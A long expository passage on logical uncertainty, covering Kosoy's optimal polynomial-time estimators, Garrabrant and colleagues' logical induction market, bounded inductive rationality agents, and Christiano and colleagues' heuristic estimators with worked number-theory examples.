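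At a budget of a million, 2/√l is 0.46. Always answering 1/2 has a squared error of only 0.25, so the bound is useless there. Reducing it to 0.01 would take programs of 40,000 bits and a budget with about 12,000 digits. The bound shrinks much too slowly to be negligible, but it counts as small on the log-log scale. This step of the proof therefore requires the averaged standard, as does comparing budgets.

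The method, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the hypothesis from a set that best fits the data. Kosoy relates the result to a theorem in learning theory that a learner can find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in the set, even if none of them is right. Because the hypotheses here are programs, the method also resembles Levin's universal search, which tries all programs until one solves the problem. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues also learns from solved questions, but it has to find the answers itself by searching for proofs, whereas here the generator supplies them.

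The estimator needs no advice beyond what the generator uses, so if the generator is uniform, the estimator is too. It is still optimal against competing estimators that have logarithmic advice, because their advice is short enough to be included in a program that the search tries at a larger budget.

### One claim for each size

A uniform optimal estimator may not exist without a generator of solved examples. The clearest cases are problems whose answer depends only on the size k. Any sequence with one claim for each k has this form, including the Benford sequence, "the first digit of 3↑ᵏ3 is 1".

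Suppose P is a uniform optimal estimator for such a sequence under the negligible standard. Its squared error exceeds that of the estimator that always answers 0 by at most some negligible ε₀(k), and that of the estimator that always answers 1 by at most some negligible ε₁(k). For each k, one of these two estimators has zero error, so P's squared error is at most ε₀(k) + ε₁(k), which is negligible.

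Kosoy proves more generally that a uniform optimal estimator is also optimal against rivals with advice of constant length. If the advice has at most three bits, there are only 15 possible strings, counting the empty one. We can write 15 uniform programs, each with one of these strings built in. P nearly matches each of them, so it nearly matches a rival that switches between them from one size to the next. One bit of advice can record whether a claim is true, so a rival with that bit can always be right.

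MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a summary of the theory, explains that a problem may lack a uniform optimal estimator because several estimators are incomparable and no single estimator improves on all of them. For example, "always yes" and "always no" are each perfect on some sizes and as bad as possible on the others, and matching both would amount to computing the answers.

So a constant estimate of 30.1% is not optimal for the Benford sequence. Whenever the first digit is not 1, the constant estimate has a squared error of about 0.09, while always answering "no" has no error. If no fast algorithm can find these digits, the sequence has no uniform optimal estimator. With one bit of advice it does have an optimal estimator, but this only reads out the stored answer, so the theory gives no intermediate probabilities in either case.

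I think of this as a consequence of where each theory takes its averages.

Garrabrant and colleagues count frequencies along the sequence, while Kosoy averages only over questions of the same size. Intermediate probabilities become possible again when there are many questions of each size. If we draw n at random from all numbers with k digits, advice of constant length cannot store the answers, and 30.1% may well be an optimal estimate of the probability that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1.

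The log-log standard doesn't avoid the problem, because it averages over budgets and not over sizes. Suppose a uniform estimator P is optimal for a sequence under that standard. Kosoy turns it into an algorithm that computes the sequence:

1. Choose a random budget t up to a quasi-polynomial limit of 2^((log p(k))^m), with probability roughly proportional to 1/(t × log t).
2. Run P with that budget and round its estimate to 0 or 1.

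P's errors add up to at most a constant times log log p(k), while the scale up to the limit has length m × log log p(k). The average error is therefore at most a constant divided by m, so a large enough m makes the algorithm right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes mistakes rare. A sequence that no randomised algorithm can compute in quasi-polynomial time therefore has no uniform optimal estimator under this standard either. Diagonal arguments produce some such sequences.

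### Translating one problem into another

Complexity theorists often settle many problems at once with reductions. A reduction is a fast translation of each question in problem A into a question in problem B that has the same answer, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. When questions are drawn from a probability distribution, the translation must also avoid turning typical questions into rare ones, because a good algorithm for B may fail on rare questions.

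These conditions are not enough for optimal estimators, as Kosoy shows with the hidden bit. In problem A, each question consists of two strings x and y, and the answer is their inner product, which is easy to compute. Problem B is the hidden bit, where the question gives g(x) in place of x. Replacing x with g(x) is a fast translation from A to B that keeps every answer the same and produces exactly the right distribution of questions. The best estimate for B is 1/2. Using this estimate for A gives a squared error of 1/4, because the translation discards x, which a fast algorithm could use to answer A without error.

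Kosoy therefore requires a reduction to be approximately invertible. A fast algorithm must take a translated question and randomly generate original questions that could have led to it, with nearly the right frequencies. In the example, this means recovering x from g(x), which no fast algorithm can do if g is one-way.

With this condition, an optimal estimator for B gives an optimal estimator for A. Suppose some estimator Q were noticeably more accurate on A. Given a question from B, we could generate a question from A that translates into it and apply Q. The two questions have the same answer, so this method would be noticeably more accurate on B than the optimal estimator, which is a contradiction.

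The translation may also use random choices and preserve the answer only on average. The estimator then translates the question many times and averages the results. The translated questions don't need to have exactly the distribution of B, as long as a fast algorithm can compute weights that turn one distribution into the other.

### A single problem for all of NP

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. Kosoy adapts a standard construction to obtain a complete problem for the NP problems whose questions a fast algorithm can generate. Every such problem reduces to the complete one by an approximately invertible reduction. These problems need not be samplable, because samplability also requires a fast algorithm to generate the answers along with the questions.

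Each question in the complete problem includes two random strings, a and b, which serve as programs. Program a runs for a limited time and generates a string x. The question is whether some string y of a given length makes program b accept x and y within the time limit. To translate a question x from a particular NP problem, we write down the program that generates that problem's questions and the program that checks its proofs, pad each with random bits to the required length, and attach x. To invert the translation, we only need to read x.

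If the two programs have 100 bits each, a random string begins with them with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰. This probability doesn't depend on k, so the permitted error grows only by a constant factor, which the definition ignores. In practice, though, an estimator could be wrong about every question from the original problem without noticeably changing its overall score.

A similar construction gives a complete problem for exponential time. The post *towards reflection with relative optimal predictor schemes* says this problem probably has no uniform optimal estimator under reasonable standards of error, but proves that one exists when algorithms can consult certain oracles, hypothetical devices that answer a fixed set of questions in a single step.

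Whether the complete NP problem has an optimal estimator depends on how much advice is available. With logarithmic advice it has one, as every problem does. Without advice, Kosoy considers one unlikely, because it would lead to quasi-polynomial randomised algorithms for sequences of NP claims with one claim for each size. The question is open for advice of constant length. Such advice can store the answer for each size, so the argument against estimators without advice does not apply, but the existence proof needs advice that grows with the budget. If the complete problem has an optimal estimator with constant advice, so does every NP problem whose questions a fast algorithm can generate.

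## How does logical induction give a probability to every mathematical sentence?

Kosoy's estimators require a probability distribution over a set of questions, and they give no intermediate probabilities for a sequence with one claim of each size. Logical induction assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, without needing a distribution over them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price at which the reasoner must accept bets. They weaken the Dutch book argument, requiring only that no fast betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited amount.

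Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from a good reasoner about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of these: a program can compute the probabilities, and no practical bookmaker can exploit them. They then proved that ten of the others follow.

### A market in unproved sentences

Logical induction divides time into days. On day n, a slow deductive process outputs a finite list of sentences, Dₙ, which includes every sentence from the earlier lists. For example, Dₙ could be every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

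Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 20 cents expresses a probability of 20%. The reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price.

A trader is a strategy for trading with the reasoner. For each day, it names some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares of each to buy or sell, which may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. A program must be able to write out the orders for day n in time polynomial in n, so traders get more computing time on later days. Garrabrant and colleagues note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial.

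### A trade on the digits of π

Let φₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿth decimal digit of π is a 7". It is easy to write down, but suppose the deductive process doesn't settle it until day 10ⁿ. Suppose also that on each day n, the reasoner gives φₙ a probability of 20%, although only one in ten of these digits is a 7.

A trader who sells one share receives 20 cents and owes $1 if the digit is a 7. The trader therefore gains 20 cents nine times out of ten and loses 80 cents otherwise, which is an average gain of

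0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.10

Selling a share every day would still be reckless, because the trader's possible loss grows without limit. By day 1,000, the deductive process has settled only the 10th, 100th and 1,000th digits, which are 5, 9 and 9. The theorems published so far don't rule out that the other 997 digits are all 7s, in which case the trader would be down $797.

A more careful trader sells a new share only after the deductive process has settled the previous one. The table shows how that trader might fare after an unlucky start.

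| Settled sales | 7s among them | Received | Paid out | Balance | Worst case with one more share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $2 | $3 | −$1 | −$1.80 |
| 100 | 11 | $20 | $11 | $9 | $8.20 |
| 1,000 | 101 | $200 | $101 | $99 | $98.20 |

If the share of 7s tends to 10%, the balance eventually rises by about 10 cents per sale. It therefore has a lower limit but no upper limit, which is how Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation.

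### The criterion

The exact definition needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" to every sentence in Dₙ and follows the usual logical rules for "and", "or" and "not". Until the deductive process establishes that 271 divides 7614829, a plausible world may assign "true" to "7614829 is prime".

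In any given world, a trader's holdings have a definite value, which is the cash received minus the cash paid, plus $1 for each share held in a true sentence and minus $1 for each such share sold. A trader exploits the reasoner's prices if the set

{ value in W of all trades up to day n : n = 1, 2, 3, …; W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them. A reasoner whose prices satisfy it is a logical inductor.

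Traders can profit even from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence by itself. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears among the published theorems, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead without learning which sentence is true, and could exploit the reasoner by repeating the purchase while the prices stayed the same.

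### Why orders must change gradually

Since the orders can depend on the day's prices, a trader can react to a price as the reasoner sets it. If traders could react abruptly, no reasoner could meet the criterion. Let χ be the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", and consider a trader who buys a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At 49 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents, while at 50 cents, χ is false and the trader gains 50 cents. The trader profits whatever price the reasoner sets.

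Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of an order to be a continuous function of the prices. A trader may buy a whole share of χ at 49 cents or less and sell a whole share at 51 cents or more, but its order must pass through every size in between as the price rises from 49 to 51 cents. This trader does nothing at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this continuity requirement as allowing traders to read prices only to a finite precision.

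### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices that withstand them. It has four parts.

The algorithm lists every combination of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops each program when it reaches its limit. Every polynomial-time trader therefore appears somewhere on the list. The algorithm needs these limits because no program can recognise exactly which programs run in polynomial time. On day n, it uses the first n entries.

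A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, but the algorithm can't determine that limit in advance. So it enters many copies of each trader in the market, with loss caps of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If an order could take a copy's losses beyond its cap in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down.

**Merging them.** The algorithm combines all the copies into one large trader. One suitable choice gives the copy of trader k with a cap of $b a weight of 2^−(k+b), so that the first trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4 and its $2 copy 1/8. Together, the copies can then lose at most

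Σ b × 2^−(k+b) = 2

dollars, where the sum runs over all k and b. There are infinitely many copies, but on any one day all the copies of a trader with sufficiently high caps place the same orders, so the program can handle them as one.

To see how the algorithm sets prices, suppose the merged trader deals in only one sentence. If it would buy at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1, there is some price in between at which it does neither, because its trades change continuously with the price. If it would not buy at 0, the algorithm can set the price to 0, since the trader gains nothing by giving shares away. If it would not sell at 1, the algorithm can set the price to 1, since a share is never worth more.

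To price several sentences at once, the algorithm uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It defines a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the merged trader would buy at the current prices, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the merged trader makes no trades in sentences priced strictly between 0 and 1, buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it gains nothing in any world. The exact prices may be irrational, but a program can search for fractions close enough to them that the merged trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.

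It follows that no polynomial-time trader on the list can exploit these prices. The merged trader can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. Suppose some trader on the list did exploit the prices while never losing as much as $b. Its copy with a cap of $b would place every order in full once it had joined the market, so its gains would have no limit. The merged trader gains at least this copy's gains times its weight, minus the $2 that all the other copies could lose. Its gains would therefore have no limit either, which contradicts the bound of $1.

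A small example shows how prices come to reflect past results. Suppose one copy, with a weight of 1/4, orders 10 × (0.10 − p) shares of φₙ at price p, so it buys below 10% and sells above it. Another copy, with a weight of 1/8, orders 10 × (0.30 − p). If no other copies trade, their weighted orders cancel at a price of 16.7%. The second copy then buys 1.33 shares a day for 16.7 cents each, although they are worth only 10 cents on average. It loses about 9 cents per digit, so after about eleven settled digits it has lost most of its dollar. The algorithm then shrinks its orders, and the price moves to 10%.

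### Prices for a single sentence

On any given day, the algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above 0, but every sentence's price converges to a probability in the long run. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy a share whenever the price fell below 40 and sell it when the price next rose above 60, making at least 20 cents per cycle without ever holding more than one share. The trader would exploit the prices, so they can't keep swinging like this. The formal proof replaces the sudden switches between buying and selling with gradual ones.

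Similar trades show that the limiting prices are coherent. If the price of a theorem stayed at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the deductive process published it and then buy a share every day, gaining 10 cents each time.

The price of an undecidable sentence converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the axioms don't refute φ but its price tends to 0. A trader with $1 can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, without ever spending more than the dollar. φ is always true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1. The number of shares grows without limit, so the trader exploits the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the limiting price is at least a constant times 2^−κ, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ.

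Logical inductors therefore don't satisfy Gaifman's condition, since the probability they give a true general claim that the axioms can't prove stays below 1 forever. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski showing that no computable method can satisfy both Gaifman's condition and a weak form of coherence while remaining uncertain about undecidable sentences.

The same pattern holds for the consistency of Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms" tends to 1. The price of the unrestricted claim that the axioms are consistent doesn't tend to 1, because Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

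Because some doubt remains, axioms can be added later. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Early on, this ratio can exceed 1 (12 cents divided by 1 cent is 12, for example), so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. They prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom.

### Patterns that the prices follow before a proof arrives

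A program that answers 1/2 until it finds a proof also eventually gives every theorem probability 1. Logical inductors do better on sequences of theorems. If a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the probability a logical inductor gives φₙ on day n tends to 1 as n grows, however long the deductive process takes to prove φₙ.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once, but they can prove it for each input, since running the program shows its output. Confirming the claim for input n takes until day f(n), where f may grow as fast as we like. Suppose the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" kept falling below 95 cents on day n. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process confirmed the claim, and repeat. Each purchase would earn at least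 5 cents, and the trader would never have more than $1 at stake.

The choice to check sentence n on day n matters little, because the result also covers faster schedules. A fast program can list only the even-numbered theorems, and applying the result to that list shows that the price of φ₂ₙ must be close to 1 by day n. The same holds for the theorems at positions n² and n³.

The reasoner often can't tell which of several claims is true, even when it is clear that exactly one is. The slow program outputs one of three numbers, so the prices for "the output on input n is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" should add up to $1. If they added up to only 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and later collect $1. The sum of the prices on day n therefore tends to $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to every linear relation that a fast program can list. For example, if exactly three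 sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices tends to $3.

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues had already defined inductive coherence mainly by the rule for groups of three. The definition also requires the probability of a contradiction to tend to 0. Together, these conditions imply timely belief in theorems. If φₙ is a theorem, exactly one sentence in the group "φₙ, contradiction, contradiction" is true, so the three probabilities must add up to nearly 1. Since the probability of a contradiction is near 0, the probability of φₙ must be near 1.

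One algorithm modifies Demski's random process. At stage n it runs 2ⁿ random programs for 2ⁿ steps each and reads each program's output as a list of claims. It keeps a list unless it finds a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols that the list contradicts what it has already kept. It also rejects any collection that would contradict both a sentence and its negation. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the collection.

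Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know how to reconcile inductive coherence with their work on the Benford test. The logical induction criterion covers both logical relations and frequencies, because a trader can profit from mistakes about either.

### Frequencies and calibration

The careful seller of π shares shows why prices come to match frequencies. Its strategy relies on 7s making up 10% of the particular digits it trades. The theorem therefore assumes, much as for an irreducible pattern, that every fast method of selecting infinitely many sentences from the sequence gives the same frequency p of true ones. Here the method may also respond gradually to the prices. If the axioms also settle every sentence in the sequence, the price of sentence n on day n tends to p.

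In some unpredictable sequences, the share of true sentences never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. Every sentence in a block claims that the same remote digit of π is even, and each block uses a different digit. A reasoner that can't compute the digit should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But after four blocks, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences share one truth value. If the fourth block's digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences given 50% are true. If the next block's digit is then odd, the share falls below 10%.

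A stronger version of the theorem covers this case. It requires the frequency to be p only for selections that put a limited total weight on the sentences between day n and some later day f(n), when earlier answers may be available. Such a selection can't put much weight on any single block, so its frequency can settle at 50% even though the overall frequency keeps swinging, and the price still tends to 50%.

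The calibration theorem also has to allow for such swings. It covers the days on which the price of that day's sentence lies between a and b, provided there are infinitely many such days and the axioms settle all the sentences. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, its limit lies between a and b. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often, but it may be far outside it for long periods in between. The guarantee is stronger when a fast program can find each answer before the next question comes up. In that case, the average difference between price and truth value tends to 0.

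### Prices for claims about the prices

The reasoner's prices are the output of a program, so the language contains sentences about them. One example is the sequence of sentences "the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents", with one sentence for each day n. The reasoner's price for that day's sentence tends to $1 on days when the sentence is true by a clear margin and to $0 on days when it is false by a clear margin.

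Logical induction also works for sentences like χ, which refer to their own price. For example, the sentence for day n might be "today's price for this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price were often below 75 cents, the sentence would be true on those days, and a trader could buy shares and gain at least 25 cents on each. If the price were often above 85 cents, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore tends to 80 cents, and gets so close that no polynomial-time trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below. By the same reasoning as for calibration, the share of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

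The reasoner also anticipates its later prices. If sentences priced at 30 cents on day n reliably rose to 60 cents by day 2n, traders would buy them on day n and push the price up. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the reasoner's day-n expectation of its later price.

### Running time and slow convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and say it uses resources inefficiently. It is slow partly because it has to find the prices, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist without giving a fast way to find them. If the merged trader dealt in 20 sentences, trying every combination of prices in one-cent steps would mean testing about 10⁴⁰ combinations. Capping the losses can also require checking every plausible combination of truth values, and 20 sentences can have up to about a million of these.

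A better algorithm could run faster, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time, as the traders it withstands do. Suppose a polynomial-time program computed the prices. A trader could run the same program on the self-referential sentence for day n, "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", and learn in advance whether it was true. The trader would then buy one share if the sentence was true and sell one if it was false. Because the trader fixes this order without reading the price from the market, the order doesn't break the continuity rule. Each trade would gain at least 50 cents. By waiting for the deductive process to confirm each result before trading again, the trader would exploit the prices.

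Garrabrant and colleagues mention limiting the traders to about n² steps on day n. The resulting inductor would run faster but miss patterns that only traders with more computing time could find.

The guarantees also don't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. A reasoner could therefore price every sentence at 0 for a billion days and still be a logical inductor, though the actual algorithm doesn't do this.

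Also, no program can compute, for every sentence and margin, how long to wait until the price stays within that margin of its limit. If one could, running the inductor for that long would give the coherent limiting probabilities to any desired accuracy. The example of the program q, which outputs the opposite of its predicted value, showed that no algorithm can do this.

The trade on the digits of π shows how slow the learning can be. The careful seller trades on day 1, waits until day 10 for the answer, then trades again and waits until day 10 billion. The answer to the third trade arrives on a day whose number has about ten billion digits. At an average of 10 cents per trade, this trader needs about ten trades to make even $1, and until some trader has made substantial gains, the criterion does little to force the price down from 20%. Cleverer traders could hold many small positions at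 once, but their gains would still depend on how fast the answers arrive.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out two further gaps. The theory gives no upper limits on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and no usable estimates of how much computation a given task requires. For example, we can't use it to work out whether a million steps are enough to estimate the probability of a particular claim well.

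### From prices to choices

A bettor has to make a decision as well as assign a probability. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain why choosing the option with the highest expected value under a logical inductor's prices fails. The reasoner would need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it chose an option that it is not going to choose.

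They illustrate the difficulty with an offer that depends on the agent's own program. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option would know its own choice. If it were going to choose A, B would be worth 1, so it should choose B. If it were going to choose B, B would be worth 0, so it should choose A.

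Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives. The agent faces a sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and states an estimate of the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, has to meet two conditions:

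- In the long run, its estimates are not too high on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

So the agent may ignore an attractive promise only if the hypothesis has a bad record. In the example, one hypothesis always recommends A and promises 0.5. The agent receives exactly 0.5 whenever it tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least 0.5. Since these estimates must not be too high on average, the agent has to earn at least 0.5 on average, which it can do only by choosing A almost always.

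Bets on remote binary digits of π work in a similar way. Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays the value of a digit, 0 or 1, and a guaranteed payment of x. If no hypothesis can predict the digits, a BRIA learns to take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option's payoffs look random to the agent and a fast program can compute their means, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means.

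The algorithm holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and can bid the reward it promises, up to its balance. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that one that lost money through bad luck can bid again. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total allowance per round tends to 0, so the allowances don't inflate the estimates in the long run, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

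This method can also be slow. With that version of the allowance, hypothesis number 100 couldn't make a first bid of 0.6 until a round whose number has about 2,600 digits. If the allowance shrank like 1/√n instead, the hypothesis could make that bid after about 9 million rounds, but the larger allowances would let the agent overestimate its rewards for longer.

Each round takes much less computation than in the known logical inductor, partly because the agent only has to find the highest bid in an auction, not a list of prices that balances all the orders. If the hypotheses take at most about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can be any suitably computable function that grows without limit, however slowly. For example, if the hypotheses take t² steps and q(t) is log log t, the agent needs only about t² × log log t steps.

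Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that an agent can't be as fast as its hypotheses, except in trivial cases. If it were, one hypothesis could simulate the agent, always recommend an option the agent does not choose, and promise slightly more than the agent's estimate. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, and so would not be a BRIA.

The theory has surprising consequences when two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Familiar learning methods, such as those that minimise regret, end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. An agent learns about defection only from the rounds in which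 it defects, so if the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, defection appears to give low rewards. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because the agents can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

BRIAs don't assign coherent probabilities to sentences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would imply coherence. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor combined with random or pseudorandom choices.

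## Can an estimate come from the structure of a question instead of from past answers?

The bettor who gave 7614829 a 24% chance of being prime got that figure from an argument that treated divisibility by different primes as independent. The bettor had not checked how earlier plates turned out, whereas a logical inductor would learn such odds from settled questions. Mathematicians often argue from presumed independence, but nobody has written down exact rules for doing so. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe what such rules would have to achieve.

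A heuristic estimator is modeled on a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid. The estimator is an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). If Y is 1 when some claim is true and 0 when it is false, the guess is a probability. Neither program searches for arguments itself. One valid proof is enough to settle a statement, but any heuristic argument may be overturned later, so the estimator has to combine several. It must also return a guess when it has no arguments.

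*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. One argument shows that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876², so the digit for √101 is 5 and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After twenty such arguments, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

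### The presumption of independence

An estimator can estimate a sum by adding its estimates of the terms, but products need a further rule. Christiano and colleagues propose that, when no argument connects two quantities X and Y, the estimator should treat them as uncorrelated and estimate XY as G(X) × G(Y). For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The mathematician Terence Tao had described essentially the same rule in 2012.

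The standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. By the prime number theorem, "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" each have a probability of about 1/ln N for numbers up to N. If the two events are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases, so the estimated probability that there are infinitely many pairs is 1.

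The two events are related, and we can correct for this one prime at a time. Both numbers are odd for half of all x, rather than the quarter expected under independence, so the estimate doubles. Neither number is a multiple of 3 for one third of all x, rather than the expected 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16. Together, the factors for all primes raise the estimate by about 32%.

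The same rule also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, again with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities allow for chance but not for overlooked relations. Chance explains why a prediction can be about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100 when there are actually four. An overlooked relation can change the answer completely, and it can't be detected from the estimate.

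### Sums of equal powers

The equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ shows how much a further argument can change an estimate. There are roughly N³ triples of whole numbers a, b and c of about size N. In each, aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ are both about size Nⁿ, so if they are unrelated, the chance that they are equal is about N⁻ⁿ. The expected number of solutions of about size N is therefore N³ × N⁻ⁿ = N³⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor. We add this up for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to cover all sizes.

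| Power n | Expected solutions of about size N | Total over all sizes | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N | infinite | infinitely many, such as 3² + 4² = 5² |
| 3 | constant | infinite, growing like log N | none |
| 4 | 1/N | finite, with about 2/N from size N upwards | none |

For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues count more carefully. For a fixed a and any b up to a, a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴, a range of a⁴ whole numbers. Since b can take a values, the range contains that many sums, along with about 0.19a fourth powers. The expected number of sums that are fourth powers is therefore a × 0.19a / a⁴ = 0.19/a². Adding this up over all a, with the number of fourth powers rounded down each time, gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists.

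Several small arguments then revise this figure:

- The case a = 6 accounts for about 0.5 percentage points. The only fourth power in its range is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ is not a fourth power, so the estimate falls to 2.3%.
- If a and b share a factor, dividing it out gives a smaller solution. Only triples without a shared factor offer a new chance, which reduces the estimate to 1.4%.
- Numbers of both kinds are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%.
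- Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

None of these changes the conclusion, and checking more cases soon strengthens it. By the original count, values of a above some limit A contribute only about 0.19/A, so if a search up to 1,900 finds nothing, the remaining chance is about 0.01%.

For n = 3, the expected number of solutions is about one for a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would have a chance of about e⁻³, or 5%. That is suspicious but could still be bad luck. The explanation is a formula, known for centuries, that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Christiano and colleagues add that a more careful analysis shows every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability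 that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. The naive estimate was wrong because it treated each size as an independent chance of a solution.

A naive estimate that predicts a few very large solutions can also be right. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. There are about N⁴ candidates of size N, each with a chance of about N⁻⁴ of being a solution, so the expected total again grows like log N. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and the smallest one is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴. The estimate is the same for the two equations, so only a further argument can show which one has solutions.

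### Reasons and samples

Suppose a quantity is the sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, and nothing suggests whether they are positive or negative. We compute 1,000 randomly chosen terms and find that each is 7. Anyone who learns from examples will estimate the sum at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. An estimator that uses only structure will raise its estimate from 0 to 7,000, the sum of the computed terms.

The first answer is clearly better, and Christiano and colleagues accept that reasoning from samples can be more convincing than a heuristic argument. They set samples aside because they don't explain why the terms are all 7, and because they think the structural part of reasoning is simpler to formalise separately. It also takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell whether an event has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ or 2⁻⁵¹², whereas an argument from structure may distinguish the two quickly. Most of the applications they have in mind are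 of this kind, such as estimating how often a neural network fails when failures are too rare for tests to find.

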